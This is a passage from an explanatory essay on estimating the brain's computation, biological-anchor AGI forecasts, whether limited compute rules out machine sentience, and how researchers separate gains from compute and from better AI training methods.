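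The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase roughly 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature. A computer using the same power could perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if it erased one bit per operation, or about 10^21 if it erased eight. This limit is not certain, because a computer can in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, and the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP. Even so, several of the experts were confident that the brain's useful computation falls well below the limit.

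Finally, the communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's synapses each second and looked at how much arithmetic supercomputers can do for each signal they pass. This gave a range of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A looser comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not checked either figure.

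Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. If 10^15 is right, a single H100 is fast enough to run a mind, which would be strong evidence against the hardware floor claim. The different methods mostly give overlapping ranges, but many of the same gaps in neuroscience affect them. Carlsmith also warned that the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures, and that neuroscientists had reached no consensus.

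### Dettmers's much higher estimate

Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, put the brain at a minimum of 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million times Carlsmith's central figure. He concluded that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. Much of his total comes from dendrites, the branching fibres through which neurons receive their inputs. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, and Dettmers argued that this makes a single neuron comparable to a whole image-recognition network. His estimate multiplies six numbers:

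| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Updates per second | 200 |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 |
| Recent moments that matter at each synapse | 5 |
| Dendrite branches per neuron | 250 |
| Recent moments that matter on each branch | 5 |
| Product | 1.075 × 10^21 |

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to build AI that works like the brain, criticised this in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* (2021). Multiplying synapses by branches means doing a separate calculation for every pairing, although each synapse sits on only one branch. Byrnes thought a program could calculate the effect of each synapse and then combine the results branch by branch. That takes about 10,000 + 250 calculations per neuron instead of 10,000 × 250, which is more than 200 times fewer. The program could also keep a running record of each neuron's state instead of going back over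 five earlier moments, and it could skip most of the synapses where nothing had happened recently. Together these changes reduce the total about 50,000-fold. Byrnes deferred to Carlsmith's report rather than offering the result as his own estimate, but in December 2025 he wrote that he was more confident than ever in this part of the criticism.

Dettmers also argued that his total leaves out learning, the activity of genes and proteins inside neurons, and the glial cells that surround them. Byrnes replied that biological complexity is a poor guide to how much computation is needed. A transistor is also enormously complicated if one models it in full, but very little of that complexity does useful computing. And a programmer can keep a rhythm with one line of code, where the brain uses a baffling circuit. Some of the chemistry that Dettmers left out may be important, but most of it is slower,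 rarer or less precise than spikes, so it would be surprising if it restored a factor of 50,000.

Even Dettmers's figure no longer looks out of reach. It is about five times the peak speed of Colossus in March 2025, and the leading machines would close that gap in less than two years if they kept growing at their recent rate. His estimate therefore supports the claim that AGI needs a giant data centre better than the claim that AGI is another century away.

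### Running a mind and producing one

These figures are all for running a mind that already exists. Producing one also takes computation, and today's AI takes far more to train than to run. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

Growing up gives a rough idea of what it might take to produce a human mind. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs

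10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 s ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Colossus, at 40% of its peak speed, would get through this in about three and a half hours.

AI developers have already trained models with far more computation than a 30-year upbringing takes. Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) puts the training of GPT-3 in 2020 at about 10^23 FLOP. For later models, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) quotes the AI model Claude's summary of Epoch AI's estimates, which gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, over 10^26 for GPT-4.5 and about 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5. GPT-5 is not an AGI, yet it took about 50 times as much computation as the upbringing. These estimates are second-hand and OpenAI keeps the real numbers secret, but they would have to be very wrong to change the comparison.

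The comparison does depend on how fast the brain really is:

| Assumed speed of the brain | Computation in 30 years | Compared with training GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 5,000 times less |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 50 times less |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | Twice as much |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^30 FLOP | 20,000 times more |

If Carlsmith's central figure is about right, GPT-5's weaknesses can't be explained by less computation alone than a person performs while growing up. Its method of learning must be less efficient, or a child must start with a large advantage. The second is at least partly true, because evolution has shaped the brain a child is born with. If the brain's computation is instead equivalent to 10^17 FLOP/s or more, too little training could still explain the weaknesses.

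However, a developer has to produce a mind only once. Moravec noted in 1998 that every animal has to learn for itself, whereas people can copy what one machine has learned to any number of others. The computation in a 10^26 FLOP training run would be enough to run a mind at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 3,000 years, or about 3,000 such minds for a year. So the first organisation that can afford to train an AGI could probably run many copies of it.

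### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his estimates in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, then asked when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. To answer the question about training, she used six quantities that she called biological anchors, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes:

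- **Lifetime:** the computation that a brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- **Evolution:** the computation that all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.
- **Neural network (three versions):** the cost of training a network with about the processing power of a brain, for short, medium and long horizons.
- **Genome:** the cost of training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

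The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. In simplified form,

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

so lengthening the horizon from a second to an hour makes training 3,600 times more expensive. Cotra also made large adjustments. Her central estimate for the lifetime anchor, using the methods of 2020, was about 10^28 FLOP, or 10,000 times the simple product of brain speed and time. For the short-horizon network it was about 10^31.

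She weighted each anchor, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, and projected chip prices, spending on chips and algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AGI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first but know almost nothing about the other two. Yudkowsky compared their method to forecasting AGI from the brain's energy use. The brain needs 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive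 as soon as a computer can be supplied with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently.

The comparison with energy is a little unfair. A program can use a million times more energy on an old computer than on a new one, but it needs about the same number of operations on both. We can therefore learn more about a task from the number of operations than from the energy used. The brain's operation count would be a good guide to how much computation AGI needs if developers found methods about as efficient as the brain's. But nobody knows whether they will, so Yudkowsky's main point stands.

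He also objected to Cotra's treatment of progress in algorithms as a steady fall in the compute a task requires. He calculated that, at her rate, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016. He found this absurd because he thought the earlier methods would not have worked at all.

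Cotra's dates now look too late, according to Alexander's 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten. The forecast implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold, because the compute used in training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and better methods made that compute about three times as effective each year. Cotra had allowed only about 1.3-fold a year for better methods, mainly on the basis of one paper about an image-recognition task that was already fairly easy. Over five years, the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth compounds to a factor of about 230. With the actual growth rates, Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model gives AGI in about 2030 instead of 2043.

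Alexander regards this as one bad number in a mostly sound model. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes (tiny worms), and *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues instead that a method that produces such an irrelevant number deserves little trust elsewhere. Averaging guesses helps only if each has some connection to the truth. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that removing them barely changes the forecast.

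Events so far can't settle this, because they have tested only the non-biological part of the model, the growth in compute and efficiency, which researchers can measure every year. Nobody can check how much compute it takes to train AGI until somebody trains one. The revised date of 2030 depends on the same untested anchors as the old one, so its agreement with many current forecasts is only weak evidence that the anchors are right.

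### How brain-based estimates go wrong

Estimating the brain's computation by counting its parts requires choosing a level of detail, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. An H100 chip contains 80 billion transistors and runs at well over a billion cycles a second. Counting every possible switch of every transistor would give about 10^20 operations a second, 100,000 times the chip's real speed in FLOP/s. Counting every event at every synapse could exaggerate the brain's useful work in the same way. Simulations of cortex don't show which details matter because, as Dettmers pointed out, they can reproduce the brain's electrical activity without anyone learning what the activity is for.

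Another mistake is to compare the brain's useful speed with a computer's peak speed. Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2013, reached about 34 × 10^15 FLOP/s on LINPACK, the benchmark used for the official ranking. On a benchmark closer to everyday scientific work, it reached 0.58 × 10^15, the figure that Dettmers used, because its processors spent so much time waiting for data. Dettmers expected deep learning to do even worse, since it needs a lot of communication between chips. He was too pessimistic, because engineers have since built much faster networks and adapted their models to them, and large training runs now commonly reach a third or more of peak speed.

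Memory could matter more than either. In 1998 Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stores about one byte. An H100 is faster than the brain by his estimate, but it has only 80 billion bytes of memory, so storing that much would take 1,250 of them. One byte per synapse was a guess, and an AGI might need far less. But a shortage of memory can also increase the number of operations. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the connections in a brain simulation, so he had to recalculate them at every step.

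The hardest part of the estimate is deciding how much to allow for machines working differently from brains. Dettmers thought it naive to expect general intelligence from much less computation than the brain performs. He argued that brains need so much food that evolution must have made them extremely efficient. Yudkowsky argued the opposite, because neurons are slow. Most can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so anything a person does at a glance must take fewer than about 100 steps in a row, and the brain compensates by doing billions of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps in a row every second. One fast machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. A computer may therefore need very little computation for some jobs that take a brain a great deal.

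Brains also had to grow, survive and run on the available food, and evolution could never start again with a new design. Yudkowsky's view of what is possible in the long run is therefore more plausible. In the short run, the brain may have the advantage, because today's AI needs far more examples than people do to learn most things.

Chess shows how far a computing requirement can fall as people learn more about a problem. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. An estimate of the search speed needed for grandmaster chess based on Deep Blue would have been at least 10,000 times too high.

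## Whether too little computation rules out machine sentience

The hardware floor claim has a counterpart for sentience, on which today's computers can't feel anything because they compute too little. The argument takes three steps:

1. A machine can be sentient only if it reproduces the brain's processing at some level of detail.
2. Reproducing the brain at that level takes a certain amount of computation.
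3. No existing machine can perform that much.

If all three steps are true, no existing machine is sentient. But they have to refer to the same level of detail, and it is easy to switch levels partway through. Step 1 is most plausible at a coarse level, such as which neurons fire and which others they affect, while step 3 is most plausible at a fine one, such as the chemistry inside each cell. Defending each step at a different level doesn't establish the conclusion. The argument also doesn't specify whose brain the machine has to reproduce, and reproducing a bee's brain would take far less computation than reproducing a person's.

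### How the amount depends on the level of detail

The simplest common model of a neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the cost at 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron for each simulated millisecond. For a human brain this gives

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 1,000 ms per second × 4 to 40 FLOP ≈ 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

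Simulating the synapses takes additional computation, often more than simulating the neurons. A more realistic neuron model, which simulates the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the cell's membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond. Researchers can also divide each neuron into compartments so that the voltage can differ between branches, which multiplies the computation by two to several hundred.

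Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the totals for finer levels in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). The table compares some of their figures with the peak speed of Colossus in March 2025:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain | Compared with Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes and synapses | 10^18 | 200 times less |
| Ion channels and currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 50 times more |
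| Concentrations of the chemicals inside cells | 10^25 | 50,000 times more |
| Where protein complexes are within each cell | 10^30 | 5 billion times more |

If the computing power of the leading machines kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the level in the second row in about 2029, the third in about 2037 and the last in about 2049. Growth could easily slow before then. Simulating individual atoms is much further off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such simulations cover a few millionths of a second at most, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second to open, so even one neuron can't yet be simulated this way.

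Nobody knows which row matters for sentience. Zanichelli and colleagues call the necessary level of detail a question for experiment, but they mean the detail a model needs to behave like the original brain. They leave consciousness aside, and it might need finer or coarser detail. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s doesn't settle the question either, because it estimates the computation needed to match the brain's abilities, which a machine might do without working like a brain.

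### What the largest brain simulations have done

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception and decision-making. The simulation had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, told GeekWire that each neuron consisted of hundreds of compartments. The institute presents the model as a way to study epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and consciousness.

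The team simulated nothing larger than a mouse cortex, though Arkhipov projected that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. The Fugaku run performed an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and keeping up with a live mouse would have taken 32 times that, or 2.3 × 10^17. The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, some 2,300 times as many as the mouse cortex, so simulating it in the same detail and in real time would take roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than twice Colossus's peak.

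The Jülich Research Centre in Germany is aiming for human scale with much simpler neurons. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, conclude that JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, about the size of the human cortex. The largest network they simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 chips of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. To estimate the memory that larger networks would need, they had each of four chips build its share of a network as if thousands of others were building the rest. No neurons fire in such a test, so it doesn't show how fast a cortex-sized network would run. The closest evidence is the team's model of a macaque's visual areas, which had 4 million neurons and took about 15 seconds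 per simulated second.

News coverage blurred the difference. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had shown that the network could run on JUPITER. The article also quotes Markus Diesmann, the project's leader, as saying that large networks do "qualitatively different things than small ones". His claim is a good reason to build a large network, but it doesn't show that this one would think.

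A Chinese team has since simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The main part of the run took almost 50 minutes, but that alone doesn't show how its speed compares with a living brain's. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the machine's peak, because the processors spent much of their time moving data. In theory, 24 H100s could do arithmetic at that rate. But the model needs the memory of at least 4,608 LineShine nodes, which is as much as 33,000 H100s have.

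None of this work shows cognition, let alone experience. The simulated mouse cortex was at rest. It had only crude sensory input, couldn't rewire itself, and lacked the chemicals that adjust how whole regions respond. Jülich's test network had random wiring. Feng and colleagues estimated the connections between regions from brain scans, but they drew the individual synapses from probability distributions, kept them fixed, and used random signals for background activity. To save memory, their program can regenerate a synapse from a random-number formula whenever it needs one. If people's memories depend on the particular connections they have formed, a brain built this way has no such memories. The researchers checked whether the firing patterns looked normal or epileptic, and gave the model no task. Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that researchers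 can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

A model's size is also a poor measure of its realism. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a Jülich model of one human hemisphere that has only 3.5 million neurons but matched both recordings from single neurons and scans of whole brain areas.

The third step of the argument also treats a slow computer as if it were an inadequate one. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that a 2013 simulation on Japan's K computer took about 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of a network of 1.86 billion neurons. At that rate, simulating an hour would take months. But if a computer performs the same steps in the same order as a brain, it is hard to see why slowness alone would remove the experience. Lack of memory is a more serious problem, because a program that doesn't fit in memory can't run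 unless it can recalculate what it fails to store. Memory has also grown far more slowly than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues find that between the fastest supercomputers of 2004 and 2024, speed rose about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold.

### What theories of consciousness imply about quantity

Sentience requires consciousness, and most theories of consciousness don't specify how many operations consciousness takes. In global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. Selecting what to broadcast is an essential part of the theory, so the workspace must have limited capacity. A system that could broadcast everything at once would not need to select.

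In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned this theory and several others into a checklist for machines. It has 14 indicators, including specialised modules, a workspace of limited capacity, feedback within perception, and a way to tell reliable perceptions from noise. None is a count of neurons, parameters or operations. The researchers concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. On this approach, adding chips can't make up for a missing workspace, and building a workspace may not take many chips.

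The checklist assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, a view called computational functionalism. In 2007 Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner pointed out that networks of fewer than ten neurons could meet the conditions of many theories of consciousness. Either such networks are conscious, which few people believe, or the theories have left something out. The missing condition could be a minimum size, which would support the argument from insufficient compute, but nobody has worked out what the minimum is or why there should be one.

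Integrated information theory, due mainly to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, makes the quantity of computation irrelevant in a different way. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts influence one another as a single whole, in a way that dividing the system would destroy, whatever program it runs. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), by Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues, works through an example in which a simple computer perfectly imitates another system without acquiring its causal structure. Under the theory, Fugaku would therefore have no more experience when running a perfect brain simulation than when running a weather forecast, whereas a chip whose physical circuits were connected like a brain might be conscious. The theory also implies that neurons can contribute to experience while silent, as long as they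 are able to fire.

The theory has lost support because of these implications. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, by the theory's mathematics, a large enough arrangement of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, even if it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that even a plain grid of gates could be conscious. Whoever is right, the theory doesn't support the argument that machines compute too little to be sentient, because it implies that the grid has a rich experience while computing almost nothing useful.

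### Whether sentience needs a living body

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. A computer program can be copied to another machine because it is separate from the hardware, but a brain may have no separate program to copy, since what a neuron does depends on its chemistry, its shape and its need for energy. Seth also thinks that the brain's most basic task is to predict and control the state of the body, and that this gives rise to feelings such as hunger and pain, which concern whether an animal will stay alive. If he is right, simulating a brain would not produce feelings.

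The usual reply is that some simulations really do what they simulate. A simulated calculator really adds, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The dispute is over whether experience is more like addition or wetness, so the comparison with storms assumes the answer. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a further reason to think it is more like addition. Suppose surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person would keep saying they felt fine, and it would be odd if their experience had faded without their noticing. Seth answers that no chip could respond exactly as a neuron does without also copying its chemistry. That may be true, but nobody has tested it, and small differences in response might not matter.

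Seth's view has some support, since every being widely accepted as conscious is alive. But these beings are also all made of cells, share a common ancestor and have nervous systems, so it is hard to tell which feature matters. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path and more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing, so on his view faster chips wouldn't make it more likely.

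In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues from energy instead. He notes that all real information processing uses energy and that the amount depends on what the processor is made of, and he concludes that minds can't be independent of their material. His premises are right, and the energy gap between brains and machines is large. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, about 35 times as much as a brain.

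But functionalists claim that anything that does the right processing has a mind, however much energy it uses. They don't claim that every material can do that processing efficiently. Energy also limits machines far less than it limited animals, since Colossus draws about 300 million watts, enough to power 15 million human brains. Thagard's argument is a good reason to expect that some materials will never support a mind in practice, but it does little to show that silicon is one of them.

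### Insects and the size of the threshold

A high computing threshold for sentience is harder to defend if animals with small brains can feel. A bee has about a million neurons. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders when both kinds offered equally sweet food, but put up with the heat for sweeter food. This suggests that they weigh harm against reward in the brain instead of recoiling automatically. It doesn't prove that they feel pain, since a short program could make the same trade-off. Still, the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which many scientists and philosophers have signed, says there is a realistic possibility that insects are conscious.

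If bees are sentient, the computing threshold for sentience is very low. A human brain has about 86,000 times as many neurons as a bee's. Dividing Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for the human brain by that number gives about 10^13 FLOP/s to simulate a bee's spikes and synapses, which a single H100 could supply, and 10^17 for its ion channels and currents, which would take about a hundred H100s. Even simulating the chemical concentrations inside a bee's cells would need only about 10^20, less than Colossus's peak. Neuron counts are a rough guide, and an insect's neurons may each do more computation than the average human neuron. But they would have to do far more before the largest machines could not simulate a bee's brain, except at the finest levels of detail.

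Researchers have simulated most of a fruit fly's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain. Of its 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. A single graphics chip can run a network of this size. The model leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the effects of chemicals such as dopamine. If flies can feel and this model can't, the difference must lie in something the model leaves out, because a modern chip can do more operations than the model needs.

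The worm *C. elegans* is a clearer example of the same point. It has about 300 neurons, and ordinary home computers have been able to simulate them for years. Yet in *What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, the median respondent gave 2045 as the year by which a faithful emulation of the worm was as likely as not, and 2125 for a human. The obstacle for the worm must be that researchers don't know enough about how its neurons work.

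Ordinary AI systems use at least as much computation as a bee may need. A language model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per word fragment. At 50 fragments a second, it uses 10^13 FLOP/s, which matches the estimate for a bee's spikes and synapses. Weather forecasting systems use far more computation, and people don't generally consider them sentient.

### Which versions of the argument survive

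Most people who make this argument probably mean that no computer can handle as many neurons and connections as a human brain has. That was true in 2013 but is now false. LineShine has handled that many using simple neurons, and if computing power keeps growing, the fine detail that Fugaku managed for a mouse will be possible at human scale in a few years. For the kind of sentience an insect might have, computers became powerful enough to defeat the argument even earlier.

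A version of the argument based on the chemistry inside human cells survives for now, because no existing machine comes within a factor of 10,000 of simulating that chemistry for a whole human brain in real time. But its defenders need a reason to think that experience depends on such fine detail, and the amount of computation needed to simulate the detail doesn't provide one. They also have to explain why a mind that ran slowly wouldn't count. Even then, they would have ruled out only machine experience like a person's, and a machine could still feel something much simpler.

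Seth's and Tononi's arguments may be right about today's computers, but they would be just as strong if those computers were a billion times faster. Lack of compute therefore shouldn't be the reason that someone who accepts them gives for why machines can't feel. Someone who rejects them should look at how a system is organised before looking at how many chips it has.

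## Separating gains from compute and gains from better methods

The scaling claim is that more compute would now add more ability than better methods would. This is hard to test because AI developers have been adding compute and improving their methods at the same time. Researchers therefore work out how much a fixed method gains from extra compute, and attribute the rest of the progress to better methods.

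### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens, because e^2 is about 7.4.

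Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula that describes the pattern. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use the best-known one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. Text is never fully predictable, so a loss of 1.69 would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The middle term is the penalty for too small a model, and the last is the penalty for too little text. Both shrink slowly, and halving the last one takes about 12 times as much text.

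The compute needed for training follows from the same two quantities:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

For each token, making the prediction takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, their formula gives a model 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, who named their own model Chinchilla, found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

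Suppose a developer has 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so that *N* × *D* is 10^23. The table applies the 2022 formula to both recommendations, taking Chinchilla's as 20 tokens per parameter:

| | Kaplan's advice (2020) | Chinchilla's advice (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 820 billion | 71 billion |
| Tokens | 122 billion | 1.41 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.036 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.323 | 0.163 |
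| Total loss | 2.05 | 1.94 |

Kaplan's model is huge but trained on too little data. A developer following Chinchilla's advice could match its loss with about a twelfth of the compute, without a new kind of network. At 10^20 FLOP, choosing Chinchilla's advice over Kaplan's would have made little difference. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small models he tested and to some parameters he left out of the count.

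These scaling laws predict loss, but people care about what a model can do. So many estimates of progress use scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

### Two ways to measure software progress

Better software lets a developer reach the same ability with less training compute. The word covers data as well as algorithms, so Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers "software progress" to the more common "algorithmic progress". Researchers express the saving as effective compute:

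effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using software five times as efficient as in a reference year, the effective compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Software progress is the yearly growth in this efficiency multiplier.

The simpler measure tracks the least training compute anyone has used to reach a chosen score. If the record fell from 10^25 FLOP to 10^24 over two years, the requirement fell by a factof about 3.2 a year, the square root of ten. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, applies this measure at many levels of ability. One weighted average of the results is a reduction of about 60-fold a year, so the compute needed for a given score halves about every two months. Epoch AI lists the study's overall guess as 20-fold a year.

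The results vary widely because few models score close to any given level. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, a fivefold reduction per month becomes 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

The alternative is to fit a single formula linking compute, ability and date to all the models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with hundreds of language models. They started from a scaling law much like Chinchilla's and multiplied *N* and *D* by efficiency factors that grow at a steady rate. In their best fit, the compute required for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got the same central estimate from a different statistical model in 2025.

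*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different benchmarks on a common scale. Among leading models, the part of ability that compute doesn't explain rose by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7, was worth 0.168 units. A year of software progress was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
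|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Fixed scores | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgment of the evidence | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some of the ranges are statistical confidence intervals, but the 1 to 50 range is the spread between three families of models. Only Ho's own guess is meant to cover all training compute, including the later stages of training that have driven much recent progress.

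Less direct estimates fall towards the lower end. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the cost of running models instead of training them. The price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. These approaches all show rapid progress, which is reassuring, but they measure different things, so their agreement on a number means less than it seems to.

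### Whitfill's criticism

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies a more basic problem with the 2024 study. The study's formula assigns every developer the same software quality in a given year, when quality clearly differs between developers. Developers also know how good their software is when they decide how much data and compute to use.

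If the developers with the best software also use the most data, the statistical fit will attribute some of the software's benefit to the data, and the estimate of software progress will be too low. The estimate will be too high if better software instead lets developers use less data. Whitfill ran simulations in which the true rate of software improvement was 45% a year. With a moderate correlation between software quality and data, the estimate was 16.5% when better software went with more data and 93% when it went with less.

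Two estimates of the exponent on data suggest which error is larger. The 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04, while experiments that avoided the problem by keeping the algorithms fixed gave about 0.37. Software progress is estimated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. The correction applies to the growth rate on a log scale, so it would reduce a threefold yearly gain to the ninth root of three, or about 1.13-fold.

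That would be a drastic revision, and Whitfill called it a first pass. The 2024 study and the experiments differed in other ways, and Ho and his co-authors had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. Ho has since described the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely. One of his reasons is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. That comparison alone suggests a yearly gain of two- to fivefold.

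### Splitting the growth

Training compute for the largest models has also been growing fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate at about 5-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues use 4.2-fold. Compute and efficiency multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software progress is 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold and the share due to software is

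log 3 / (log 3 + log 4.5) ≈ 42%

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Share due to software |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13-fold (Whitfill's rough correction) | 5.1-fold | 8% |
| 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 42% |
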